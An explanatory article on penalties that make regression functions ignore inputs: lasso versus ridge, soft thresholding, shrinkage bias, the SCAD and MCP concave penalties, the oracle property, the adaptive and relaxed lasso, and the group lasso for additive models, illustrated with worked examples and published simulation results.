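# Penalties that make a regression function ignore input variables, and how they help explain a model

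## What it means for a fitted function to ignore an input

Regression uses n data points, each with values for d input variables and a numerical outcome, to find a function f that predicts the outcome well from the inputs. When d is large, the best-fitting function almost always uses every input, most of them only slightly, which makes it hard to describe and check. A sparsity penalty is an extra term in the fitting problem that makes the function depend on only a few inputs. The best known of these penalties, the lasso, was introduced to statistics in 1996 for linear formulas. Researchers have since extended the idea to smooth curves, neural networks and polynomial expansions.

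### Fitting with a penalty

The usual measure of fit is the training error, the average squared difference between the function's predictions and the outcomes in the data. A function with enough adjustable coefficients can pass through every data point, including the noise, and then predict new points badly, which is called overfitting. The training error does not show overfitting. The textbook slides *Linear Model Selection and Regularization* explain that the model with all the inputs always has the smallest training error, whether or not those inputs are useful.

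The standard remedy is to minimise a sum:

training error of f + λ × penalty on f

Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011) organise their survey, *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, around this form. The penalty strength is λ ≥ 0. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, and as λ grows the function becomes simpler but loses some accuracy on the training data. Ridge regression, a long-established version, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. This shrinks all of them towards zero, so the fit varies less from one sample to the next. Units matter because the penalty depends on the size of each coefficient. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its coefficient a thousand times smaller, which nearly exempts it from the penalty. Analysts therefore rescale all inputs to a common spread first.

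Choosing λ requires data that the fit has not used. In fivefold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into five parts, fits the function on four of them, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The analyst then chooses the λ with the lowest average error and refits the function on all the data. Each candidate value requires five fits during cross-validation, so Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, needed 75 fits for 15 values. The error curve is often flat near its lowest point. On a credit data set with ten inputs, according to the slides, cross-validation picked a model with six, although models with four or five did about as well. A common rule in such cases is to take the smallest model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest.

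### Terms and inputs

Most of the functions in this field are basis expansions, that is, weighted sums of fixed building blocks:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + …

The analyst chooses the basis functions φ in advance and fits only the coefficients c. If each φ is one of the inputs, this is linear regression. Powers and products of inputs allow curvature and interactions, and splines (polynomial pieces that join smoothly) allow more flexible curves. Fitting is no harder than in linear regression, because f is still linear in c.

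A function f ignores input j if changing xⱼ alone never changes f(x), so f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in their j-th coordinate. A function that ignores most of its inputs has variable-level sparsity. A smooth function ignores xⱼ exactly when its partial derivative with respect to xⱼ is zero everywhere. *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation* (Follain and Bach, 2023) starts from this test.

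A function ignores an input only if its derivative with respect to that input is zero everywhere, not just at the data points. *Nonparametric Sparsity and Regularization* (Rosasco, Villa and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a single input whose observed values all lie between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. The outcome is −1 throughout the lower interval and +1 throughout the upper one. A function that fits these data perfectly is flat at every data point, so its derivative there is zero, even though the input completely determines the outcome. This problem does not arise for families of functions, such as polynomials, in which any function that is constant on one interval is constant everywhere.

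Polynomials also show why few coefficients need not mean few inputs. A polynomial of degree 2 in three inputs has nine terms besides the constant:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₁₁x₁² + c₂₂x₂² + c₃₃x₃² + c₁₂x₁x₂ + c₁₃x₁x₃ + c₂₃x₂x₃

Suppose a penalty on the separate coefficients sets seven of the nine to zero and keeps only those of x₁² and x₂x₃. The function is sparse in its coefficients, but it still uses all three inputs, so anyone computing a prediction from it would have to measure all three.

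To see what ignoring x₃ takes, collect the terms that contain it:

(c₃ + c₁₃x₁ + c₂₃x₂) × x₃ + c₃₃ × x₃²

This expression must not change when x₃ changes, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂, so c₃, c₃₃, c₁₃ and c₂₃ must all be zero. If even one of them is nonzero, the function still depends on x₃. When all four are zero, the function can keep its other five terms (x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂) and still ignore x₃. It then has more nonzero coefficients than the two-term function above but uses fewer inputs.

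Follain and Bach prove the same equivalence for expansions with any number of terms in Hermite polynomials, which are suited to bell-curve distributions. In these expansions too, f ignores an input if and only if every coefficient on a term involving that input is zero. The groups of coefficients for different inputs overlap, since the coefficient on x₂x₃ belongs to the groups for both x₂ and x₃. Removing either input therefore removes that term.

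The gap between sparsity in terms and sparsity in inputs widens quickly with the number of inputs, d. A degree-2 polynomial in d inputs has d(d + 3)/2 non-constant terms, and d + 1 of them involve any given input. For d = 100 there are 5,150 terms, and 101 of them must be removed for the function to ignore any one input. A polynomial containing only the fifty products x₁x₂, x₃x₄, …, x₉₉x₁₀₀ has less than one per cent of the terms but uses all hundred inputs.

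### Why not try every subset

The obvious way to find a function of few inputs is to fit one for each subset of the inputs and compare them. Each input is either in or out, so d inputs have 2ᵈ subsets. Three inputs give 8 subsets and twenty give about a million, which a computer can manage. Fifty give about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years at a million fits per second, and a hundred would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years at the same rate. A clever search can rule out many subsets without fitting them, but no known method is fast in every case. Lu (2026) notes in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* that problems that limit the number of nonzero coefficients are generally NP-hard.

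Stepwise selection, which adds one input at a time and always takes the one that improves the fit most, needs at most 5,051 fits for a hundred inputs, but it can miss the best model. On the credit data, the best model with three inputs uses credit rating, income and student status, and stepwise selection finds it. The best model with four inputs drops credit rating and uses number of cards, income, student status and credit limit. Stepwise selection cannot find this model because it never removes an input it has added.

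Selecting a subset of inputs is slow, and Tibshirani objected that it is also unstable, because each input is either in or out and a small change in the data can produce a very different model. A penalty that varies continuously with the coefficients avoids searching over subsets, provided that it can produce exact zeros.

### The kink at zero

Ridge regression cannot, and a problem with one coefficient is enough to show it. Let b be the value that least squares would give the coefficient c, and write τ for the strength of a ridge penalty. Minimising

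½(b − c)² + ½τc²

gives c = b/(1 + τ). If b = 0.5, a strength of 1 yields 0.25 and a strength of 99 yields 0.005. No finite strength yields zero. Now replace the square by the absolute value, which is the lasso's penalty, and minimise

½(b − c)² + λ|c|

The solution sets the coefficient to exactly zero when b lies between −λ and λ, for example when b = 0.5 and λ = 1. Otherwise, the coefficient is b moved towards zero by λ.

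The difference comes from how the two penalties behave near zero. If b is positive and c rises from 0 by a tiny amount δ, the misfit falls by about bδ. The ridge penalty rises by only ½τδ², which is negligible for small enough δ, so moving away from zero always lowers the total. The absolute value penalty rises by λδ, so moving away from zero lowers the total only if b exceeds λ. A graph of |c| has a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1, while a graph of c² is flat there. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, compare the ridge penalty to a spring, whose pull fades near its resting point, and the absolute value to gravity, which pulls on a weight just as hard near the ground and can hold it there.

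Tibshirani illustrated the two-coefficient case with a picture. Limiting the sum of absolute values confines the pair of coefficients to a square whose corners lie on the axes, where one coefficient is zero. Curves of equal training error form ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the best permitted point is where the growing ellipse first touches the square, often at a corner. The ridge constraint is a disc, which has no corners. In *Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, Chancelier, De Lara and colleagues (2025) use this geometry to construct penalties whose permitted regions have all their extreme points at vectors with at most k nonzero entries, for a k fixed in advance.

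None of this yet removes an input from the polynomial, because a kink for each separate coefficient is what produced the two-term function that used everything. The kink has to sit where all four coefficients of x₃ vanish together. The square root of their sum of squares,

√(c₃² + c₃₃² + c₁₃² + c₂₃²)

has its only kink at that point. A penalty that adds up one such root for each input is a group penalty. It encourages zeros for whole groups and, as Bach and colleagues note, does not encourage them inside a group that stays. The root is essential. Without it the penalty is a weighted sum of squares, in other words ridge regression again. Rosasco and colleagues make the matching point about derivatives: adding up the squared partial derivatives over the data measures how smooth a function is but selects no inputs, whereas taking the root for each input before adding does select.

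### Convex and concave penalties

Penalties with a kink differ in how they treat large coefficients. The slope of the penalty at a coefficient's size t is the strength of the pull towards zero. As t grows, this pull weakens under a concave penalty but never under a convex one. The table compares four penalties at strength 1.

| Penalty at size t | Slope | Slope just above zero | Slope at t = 4 | Exact zeros |
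|---|---|---|---|---|
| t²/2 (ridge, convex) | t | 0 | 4 | no |
| t (lasso, convex) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| log(1 + t) (concave) | 1/(1 + t) | 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| √t (power r = ½, concave) | 1/(2√t) | infinite | 0.25 | yes |

The lasso is convex, but its slope is constant, so it also meets the formal condition for concavity in *Robust Variable Selection in High-dimensional Nonparametric Additive Model* (2025), which requires only that the slope not increase. Most writers call the lasso convex and reserve "concave" for penalties whose slope decreases.

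Following earlier work by Fan and Li, Lv and Fan (2009) describe in *A Unified Approach to Model Selection and Sparse Recovery Using Regularized Least Squares* how the penalty's slope affects the coefficients. The penalty needs a positive slope just above zero to produce exact zeros, and a slope close to zero when t is large to leave large coefficients nearly undistorted. No convex penalty can meet both conditions, because its slope cannot decrease as t grows, so the lasso also shrinks the effects it keeps.

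Concave penalties are closer than the lasso to a count of the nonzero coefficients, which penalises every nonzero coefficient equally. *A General Theory of Concave Regularization for High Dimensional Sparse Estimation Problems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2011) describes most of them as interpolations between the lasso and that count. They also make the minimisation harder. When the training error and the penalty are both convex, any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. With a concave penalty, an algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Powers below 1 are an extreme case. Their slope at zero is infinite, so setting every coefficient to zero is a possible stopping point whatever the data.

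### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression fits smooth functions with a squared penalty and needs no explicit list of basis functions. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which measures the similarity between two data points. The common Gaussian kernel decays with the squared distance between them. Each kernel defines a space of functions with its own norm, which is large for functions that wiggle a lot, and the method minimises the average squared error plus τ times the squared norm. The solution is always a weighted sum of similarities to the n training points, f(x) = a₁k(x₁, x) + … + aₙk(xₙ, x), where x₁ to xₙ here stand for whole data points, and the weights come from solving n linear equations. This makes the method a convenient standard for flexible prediction, but it does not select inputs, because the squared penalty has no kink for any single input and a Gaussian similarity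 depends on all d coordinates at once. Follain and Bach also object that the method of Rosasco and colleagues works in such a space, which does not contain functions of one input alone, such as f(x) = x₁. This is true of the Gaussian kernel, but a polynomial kernel's space does contain such functions.

### A short list as an explanation

Tibshirani had two motives for the lasso: better prediction and easier interpretation. In one example, he used it to predict the logarithm of a blood marker from eight clinical measurements of men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The fitted model used only three of them: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. The other five, including age, have coefficients of zero. Any two patients who differ only in age therefore get the same prediction, and anyone who can run the function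 can test this by changing the age and running it again. In a ridge fit to the same data, every measurement would shift the prediction a little. Using fewer inputs also makes a function easier to study, since a function of two inputs, unlike one of eight, fits on a single graph. For this reason, Bach and colleagues consider sparse fits worth having even when the truth is not sparse, in which case the analyst is looking for the best approximation that uses few inputs. The list of inputs then describes the fitted function, which may differ from the process behind the data, and doesn't show how the function combines those inputs.

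## The lasso's shrinkage and the concave penalties that reduce it, 1996 to 2010

In the prostate example, the lasso and best-subset selection kept the same three measurements but gave them different coefficients. Tibshirani noted that the subset method's coefficients tended to be larger than those in the least-squares fit with all eight measurements, whereas the lasso's were smaller. The lasso's penalty removes the other five measurements but also shrinks the coefficients of the three it keeps. From 2001 on, statisticians proposed penalties and two-step procedures that undo most of this shrinkage.

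### Soft thresholding

Take again the problem with a single coefficient c, where b is its least-squares value:

½(b − c)² + λ|c|

As before, c is zero when b lies between −λ and λ. For b above λ, the slope of the sum, c − b + λ, reaches zero at c = b − λ, and for b below −λ the minimum is at c = b + λ. One formula covers all the cases:

c = sign(b) × max(|b| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. With several inputs, it applies to each coefficient separately if the design is orthonormal, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated in the data and each input's squared values add up to 1. The sum of squared errors is then a constant plus (b₁ − c₁)² + (b₂ − c₂)² + …, so each coefficient can be found separately.

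With λ = 1, the rule turns a least-squares value of 0.4 into 0, 1.5 into 0.5, and 5 into 4. If the noise in b has a standard deviation of 1, a value of 5 almost certainly reflects a real effect, yet the lasso reduces it by the same amount as the doubtful 1.5. Averaged over many data sets, the lasso's estimate of a real effect well above λ is still too small by λ, an error called shrinkage bias.

### How shrinkage lets in false inputs

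The lasso makes coefficients too small, and this bias also affects which inputs it selects, because the bias changes which λ predicts best.

In one example, an orthonormal design has 1,000 inputs. Ten have a true coefficient of 20, and the other 990 have a true coefficient of zero. Each least-squares estimate has a random error with standard deviation 1. The total squared error is the sum, over all inputs, of the squared difference between the fitted and true coefficients. For least squares it is about 1,000, because each input contributes about 1 on average.

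At λ = 3.3, the lasso selects almost exactly the right inputs. A null input is selected only if noise pushes its b beyond ±3.3, which happens about one time in a thousand, so the expected number of false selections is about one. But each real coefficient is too small by 3.3 on average, which adds 3.3², or about 10.9, to its squared error of 1 from noise. The total squared error for the ten real inputs is therefore about 119.

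At λ = 2, the bias adds only 4 to the prediction error for each real input, and the ten real inputs contribute 50 in total. About 4.6 per cent of the null inputs pass the threshold, which makes 45 false selections. These add only about 11 to the error, because soft thresholding moves their coefficients close to zero. The total error is about 61, roughly half that at λ = 3.3, and no other λ does noticeably better.

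Cross-validation selects λ to minimize prediction error. In this example, it tends to select a λ near 2, at which the lasso keeps about 55 inputs, 45 of them false. The real effects are twenty times the size of the noise, so a threshold of 5 would separate them from the null inputs almost perfectly, but the lasso cannot use that threshold without also subtracting 5 from every real coefficient.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved in 2004 that this conflict is general, in that the lasso keeps many null inputs at the λ that predicts best. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) starts from their result. Tibshirani's simulations show the same pattern. He generated small data sets with eight inputs, three of them real. The lasso kept all three real inputs in 95.5 per cent of the data sets but selected exactly those three in only 2.5 per cent.

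In *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, Zhang (2010) measured the conflict between accurate estimation and correct selection, using data sets with 300 points and 200 inputs, 20 of which affected the output. The lasso estimated the coefficients best at λ = 0.060 but selected exactly the right inputs most often at λ = 0.257, and even then in only 44 per cent of the data sets. When inputs are correlated, as they were here, the lasso can also select an input that has no effect, because that input makes up for the part of a real effect that the penalty has removed.

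### SCAD and MCP

*Discussion* (2008), a comment on an algorithm for concave penalties, points out that the lasso has the smallest bias of any convex penalty that can select inputs.

Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and Its Oracle Properties*, set three requirements for a good penalty:

- **Near-unbiasedness:** it should leave large coefficients almost unchanged.
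- **Sparsity:** it should set small coefficients to exactly zero.
- **Continuity:** a small change in the data should never make a coefficient jump.

The lasso fails the first requirement, ridge regression fails the second, and best-subset selection fails the third. In an orthonormal design, best-subset selection keeps the least-squares coefficient b unchanged if |b| exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, a rule known as hard thresholding. With a threshold of 1, a least-squares value of 0.99 gives 0 and a value of 1.01 gives 1.01. Penalties that raise |c| to a power below 1 also fail the third requirement. Under the penalty √|c| with λ = 1, the coefficient is zero for b just below 1.5 and about 1 for b just above it.

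Fan and Li's own penalty, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), meets all three requirements. It starts out like the lasso and then levels off. Its slope at a coefficient of size t depends on λ and on a shape parameter γ greater than 2:

- λ, if t is at most λ
- (γλ − t)/(γ − 1), if t is between λ and γλ
- 0, if t is greater than γλ

In the problem with one coefficient, this leads to a rule in three parts. If |b| is at most 2λ, SCAD applies soft thresholding. If |b| exceeds γλ, it leaves b alone. Between the two, it gives back the shrinkage gradually:

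c = ((γ − 1)b − sign(b)γλ)/(γ − 2)

Fan and Li recommended γ = 3.7. They assumed that the true coefficients were normally distributed, calculated the average error, and found that it changed little with γ and was lowest near 3.7 for fewer than 100 inputs.

Zhang's minimax concave penalty (MCP) starts to level off immediately. Its slope is λ − t/γ up to t = γλ and zero from there on. For a positive c below γλ, the slope of the whole sum is c − b + λ − c/γ, and setting this to zero gives

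c = (b − λ)/(1 − 1/γ)

This is soft thresholding followed by a division that enlarges the result. For γ > 1, it applies when b is between λ and γλ. Smaller values of b give zero, larger ones stay unchanged, and negative values mirror the positive ones. The table compares the rules at λ = 1.

| Least-squares value b | Lasso | SCAD (γ = 3.7) | MCP (γ = 3) | Hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
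| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.59 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the example with 1,000 inputs, MCP with γ = 3 and λ = 3.3 does not shrink coefficients above 9.9. It therefore leaves the least-squares values of the real inputs, all near 20, unchanged, and their total squared error is about 10, all from noise. The expected number of false selections is still about one, which adds only about 0.3 to the error. The lasso's error at the same λ was 119. Because MCP removes the bias, a high threshold no longer harms the predictions, and the same λ works for both prediction and selection.

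MCP is called "minimax" because it minimizes the maximum rate at which the penalty's slope falls. To remove the bias, the slope has to drop from λ to zero by the time t reaches γλ. MCP spreads this drop evenly, at a rate of 1/γ, which is the lowest possible maximum. SCAD's slope stays at λ until t reaches λ, so it then has to fall faster, at 1/(γ − 1). For γ = 3.7, the two rates are 0.27 and 0.37. A lower rate is better because the sum of the training error and the penalty stops being convex if the penalty's slope falls faster than the training error's slope rises. As γ grows, MCP turns into the lasso, which has the full bias but no loss of convexity. Both penalties also have group versions.

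### The oracle property

Fan and Li compared their method with an oracle, an imaginary analyst who knows in advance which inputs are real and fits only those. A method has the oracle property if, as the data grow, the probability that it sets every null coefficient to zero tends to one and its estimates of the real coefficients become as accurate as the oracle's. Fan and Li proved that, for a suitable λ, the SCAD problem has a solution with this property.

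The lasso lacks the oracle property because λ would have to meet two conflicting requirements. The noise in the coefficients falls in proportion to 1/√n. λ must fall more slowly than this noise to keep out all the null inputs, but at least as fast to keep the bias no larger than the noise. Fan and Li conjectured that no choice of λ could meet both requirements, and Zou confirmed it.

Fan and Li tested SCAD on finite data using Tibshirani's model with eight inputs, three with true coefficients of 3, 1.5 and 2 and five with coefficients of zero. They generated 100 data sets of 60 points each, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The table gives each method's median prediction error, excluding the unavoidable part due to noise, as a percentage of the error of least squares, and the average number of null inputs the method kept.

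| Method | Error relative to least squares | Null inputs kept, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 97% | 5 |
| Lasso | 65% | 1.44 |
| Best subset | 46% | 0.27 |
| SCAD (γ = 3.7) | 44% | 0.58 |
| Oracle | 30% | 0 |

SCAD closed about three fifths of the gap between the lasso and the oracle. None of the methods dropped a real input.

In Zhang's experiment, the lasso found the exact list of real inputs less often as the list grew longer. He set λ to σ√(2 log d / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is a standard value, just high enough to keep out most null inputs. With 10, 20 and 40 real inputs, the lasso found the exact list in 45, 9 and 0 per cent of the data sets. MCP, fitted with Zhang's own algorithm, found it in 77, 87 and 81 per cent, and SCAD found it in 71, 62 and 27 per cent.

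These are large gains, but the data were unusually clean. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true function divided by the variance of the noise. In Fan and Li's simulation it is about 21, so a perfect model would explain 96 per cent of the variation in the outcome. In Zhang's it ranges from about 2.5 to 10. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani write in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) that models of noisy observational data rarely explain even half of the variation, and that a fifth may be more typical. A perfect model would explain a fifth if the ratio were 0.25.

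The oracle property has little bearing on such data because it concerns what happens as n grows while the true coefficients stay fixed, so that every real effect is eventually much larger than the noise. Fan and Lv (2009), in *Non-Concave Penalized Likelihood with NP-Dimensionality*, extended the property to cases where the number of inputs grows much faster than the number of data points, but the real effects still have to be strong enough. Zhang gives a simple condition for how strong they must be for MCP. The smallest real coefficient should exceed γλ, with λ at least the standard value above. For 1,000 inputs and γ = 3, this means about eleven times the noise in a single coefficient. The effects of size 20 in the example easily meet this condition, but an effect of size 5 does not, although most analysts would consider it beyond doubt if they tested it alone.

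### The adaptive lasso and refitting

Zou showed that the oracle property does not require a concave penalty. His adaptive lasso first fits all the inputs by least squares, or by ridge regression if they are strongly correlated. It then fits a lasso in which the penalty strength for each coefficient is λ divided by the size of its first-step estimate, or by a power of that size. Inputs that looked more important in the first step therefore get a weaker penalty.

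In an orthonormal design with λ = 1 and the plain size as divisor, a least-squares value of 5 becomes 4.8, 1.5 becomes 0.83, and 0.4 becomes 0. If λ is set so that the threshold is again 3.3, the total squared error in the example with 1,000 inputs is about 14. The weights are fixed before the second step, so that step is a convex problem with no false minima. Standard lasso software can solve it after the inputs are rescaled. The first step is the weak point, because least squares has no unique solution when there are more inputs than data points. Zou suggested ridge regression for such data but left open whether the theory would still hold.

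A simpler remedy is to choose the inputs with the lasso and then refit their coefficients by least squares. This removes the shrinkage from every selected input, including the false selections. In the example at λ = 2, refitting reduces the error of the ten real inputs from 50 to 10. It also restores the 45 false coefficients to their full least-squares values, each beyond ±2, and these contribute about 259 to the error. The total rises from 61 to 269. The analyst therefore has to choose λ again for the refitted function. At λ = 4, the total error is about 11, with almost no false selections.

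The relaxed lasso, which Meinshausen proposed in 2007, makes the amount of refitting adjustable. Hastie and colleagues use a simplified version that mixes the two sets of coefficients:

c = w × (lasso coefficient) + (1 − w) × (refitted coefficient)

Cross-validation or a separate validation set determines both λ and the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. If the signal is strong, a small w allows a high λ and a short list of selected inputs. The result is close to the ordinary lasso when the signal is weak, because w stays near 1. The extra computation is slight. For 500 data points and 100 inputs, Hastie and colleagues computed the relaxed lasso for 100 values of λ and 10 values of w in less than a hundredth of a second.

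Refitting cannot add an input that the lasso left out, so *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) objects that the relaxed lasso inherits the lasso's weaknesses in selection. This is true for any given λ, but refitting also removes the main reason for choosing λ too low. In the comparison by Hastie and colleagues, the relaxed lasso selected as few inputs as best-subset selection except when the signal was weak, while the ordinary lasso consistently selected more. Refitting does not correct the errors that correlated inputs cause the lasso to make at every λ.

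### Local minima

With a concave penalty, an algorithm's starting point can determine which inputs the function uses, as an example with two inputs shows. Suppose each input has variance 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the outcome is 5x₁ plus noise. The training error is half the average squared error, and there is enough data that we can ignore sampling error. At λ = 1, the lasso has one solution, with coefficients of 4 and 0, so it selects the right input but shrinks its coefficient from 5 to 4.

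With γ = 3, MCP has its best solution at the true coefficients, 5 and 0. It also has a local minimum at 0 and 4.95, where the function uses only the wrong input. There, x₂ explains the outcome so well that the covariance between x₁ and the residual is only about 0.1, and the first coefficient stays at zero unless that covariance exceeds λ = 1. The penalised error is 0.25 higher than at the best solution, but no small step reduces it, so an algorithm that reaches this minimum stays there.

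This makes Fan and Li's theorem less useful, since the theorem guarantees that a good local solution exists but gives no way to recognise it. Their algorithm replaced the penalty with a quadratic curve at each step. Another drawback, which they acknowledged, was that any coefficient that reached zero during the algorithm stayed there.

Zou and Li proposed a better method in 2008, the local linear approximation. It replaces the penalty with its tangent at the current coefficients, so each step is a lasso with a separate penalty strength for each input. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so the penalised error cannot increase from one step to the next. If the coefficients start at zero, the first step is the ordinary lasso. For MCP with λ = 1 and γ = 3, a least-squares value of 5 gives 4 in the first step and 5 in the second, because the penalty's slope at 4 is zero. A least-squares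 value of 1.5 gives 0.5, then 0.67, then 0.72, and approaches 0.75. In the example with two correlated inputs, the method goes from the lasso's solution of 4 and 0 directly to 5 and 0. According to *Discussion*, Zou and Li showed that a single step from a good starting estimate already has the oracle property when least squares has a unique solution.

Another option, coordinate descent, adjusts one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing changes. The thresholding rules above solve each step exactly. This makes the method fast enough for genetic data with very many inputs, as *Efficient cross-trait penalized regression increases prediction accuracy in large cohorts* explains. Coordinate descent can still stop at a local minimum, as it does in the example if it starts from zero and adjusts the coefficient of x₂ first. SparseNet, which Mazumder and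 colleagues published in 2011, deals with this by starting from the lasso and lowering γ in small steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next.

Zhang's algorithm follows a single path of solutions from the point where all coefficients are zero to the unpenalised fit. He proved that the solution on this path, not just some local minimum, selects the right inputs with a probability that tends to one. The proof requires γ to be large enough to keep the problem convex among functions that use few inputs. Strong correlations between inputs require a larger γ, which brings back some of the bias.

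Concave penalties also require a choice of the shape γ. This choice mattered little in Fan and Li's simulation, where the error was 44 per cent of that of least squares with γ fixed at 3.7 and 48 per cent with γ chosen from the data. Zhang instead calculated γ from the highest correlation between any two inputs. The adaptive lasso and the relaxed lasso also have a second setting to choose.

### Faint signals

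These remedies reduce shrinkage but make the coefficients more sensitive to noise in the data. Above its threshold, soft thresholding changes a coefficient by the same amount as b. MCP with γ = 3 changes it by 1.5 times as much when b is between λ and 3λ. This extra sensitivity matters little when the real effects are far above that range, but a great deal when most of them fall inside it.

Fan and Li saw the effect in their own simulations. With 40 data points and three times as much noise, the lasso predicted best of the penalties that select inputs. It wrongly removed 0.07 real inputs per data set on average, while SCAD removed 0.27. Zou varied the noise in the same model with only 20 data points and measured the prediction error in units of the noise variance:

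| Signal-to-noise ratio | Lasso | Adaptive lasso | SCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 2.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

SCAD's error is about half the lasso's in the first row and about one and a half times the lasso's in the last. The adaptive lasso never has the largest error of the three.

*Sorted Concave Penalized Regression* proves that concave penalties benefit from strong signals and lose nothing in the worst case, when all the real effects are too faint to stand out. This seems to contradict the simulations, but the proof concerns how fast the error falls as the data grow. Two methods can share that rate while one has one and a half times the error of the other, so the simulations are the better guide for an analyst with 20 data points.

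Hastie and colleagues carried out the broadest of these comparisons, with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. They found that the lasso predicted better than best-subset selection, which does not shrink coefficients, at low ratios and worse at high ones. The two predicted equally well at a ratio of about 0.42 with 500 data points and 100 inputs, and at about 1.22 with 100 data points and 10 inputs. With 1,000 inputs and at most 100 data points, best-subset selection often did not predict better than the lasso at any ratio, although a three-minute limit on each search may have worsened its results. The relaxed lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly every setting.

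They did not test SCAD or MCP, which they expected to fall somewhere between the lasso and best-subset selection. They compared the methods on prediction and warn that comparing the lists of selected variables might give a different result. *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (2020) brings together several published comparisons that cover some of what they left out. In one, MCP beat the lasso on both prediction and selection but made more false selections than subset methods did.

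### Use in 2025 and 2026

The relaxed lasso's results have influenced later work. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) uses it as the main bias-corrected method in its simulations, on the grounds that it has matched or outperformed MCP in extensive benchmarks, and tries SCAD and MCP only on real data. Lu's 2026 textbook focuses on the lasso and its algorithms, and Lu mentions non-convex penalties in the preface as a modern extension.

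Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, showed the same shrinkage when researchers trained them with an L1 penalty (the lasso's sum of absolute values) on the strength of those features. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI replaced this penalty with a rule that keeps only the k strongest features, and researchers at Google DeepMind replaced it with a learned threshold and a penalty on the number of active features. Both changes were meant to let the remaining features keep their full strength.

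## Removing whole functions from a model, 2006 to 2013

SCAD, MCP and the adaptive lasso set individual coefficients to zero, which is enough to remove an input only if it has a single coefficient. An input whose effect is a curve has several coefficients, and all of them must be zero to remove it. The group lasso sets them to zero together by penalising the length of the vector they form. Between 2006 and 2010, statisticians used it to remove whole curves from additive models. By 2013, a penalty on derivatives had extended the idea to functions whose inputs interact.

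### Thresholding a group

Bakin proposed the group lasso in 1999, and Yuan and Lin developed it further in 2006, according to Huang, Breheny and Ma (2012), in *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models*. It minimises

training error + λ × Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖

Here cⱼ is the vector of all coefficients that belong to input j, and its length ‖cⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each coefficient belongs to only one of these groups.

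Take an input with two coefficients, c = (c₁, c₂), and let z = (z₁, z₂) be their least-squares values. If the two basis functions are orthonormal, the problem is to minimise

½‖z − c‖² + λ‖c‖

The argument for a single coefficient also works for a pair. A small step of length δ away from (0, 0) lowers the misfit by at most about δ‖z‖ and raises the penalty by λδ, so both coefficients stay at zero if ‖z‖ is at most λ.

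Inside a group that stays there is no kink. When c₂ is nonzero and c₁ is small, ‖c‖ is roughly |c₂| + c₁²/(2|c₂|), which is flat at c₁ = 0, like the ridge penalty. The full solution is

c = max(1 − λ/‖z‖, 0) × z

This soft-thresholds the length of the group's coefficient vector and leaves its direction unchanged. The table compares this rule at λ = 1 with the ordinary lasso, which thresholds each coefficient separately.

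| Least-squares values | Length | Lasso | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (2, 3) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| (4, 0.3) | 4.01 | (3, 0) | (3.00, 0.23) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 1.13 | (0, 0) | (0.09, 0.09) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the second row, the lasso removes one coefficient, but the group lasso keeps it because the other coefficient in its group is large. In the third row, the lasso removes both coefficients because each is too small, but the group lasso keeps them because their combined size exceeds the threshold.

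Larger groups pass a given threshold more easily. Suppose that the noise in each coefficient has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 2. A null input with one coefficient passes about 5 per cent of the time, while one with nine coefficients passes about 91 per cent, because nine random errors combine into a longer vector. The usual remedy is to multiply λ by the square root of the number of coefficients in the group. This raises the threshold for the group of nine to 6, which almost no null group of that size reaches.

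The group lasso has the same shrinkage bias as the lasso, since it subtracts λ from the norm of every coefficient group it keeps. Huang, Breheny and Ma expect that this bias, as in the lasso, will tend to make the group lasso keep too many groups when the analyst chooses λ for prediction.

### Curves instead of coefficients

The natural use for such a penalty is the additive model, a sum of separate curves:

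f(x) = c₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Each curve must average zero over the data, because otherwise one could add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another without changing f. If splines or other basis functions represent the curves, each basis function involves only one input. The groups then do not overlap, unlike those for a polynomial with products, and f ignores xⱼ exactly when fⱼ is zero.

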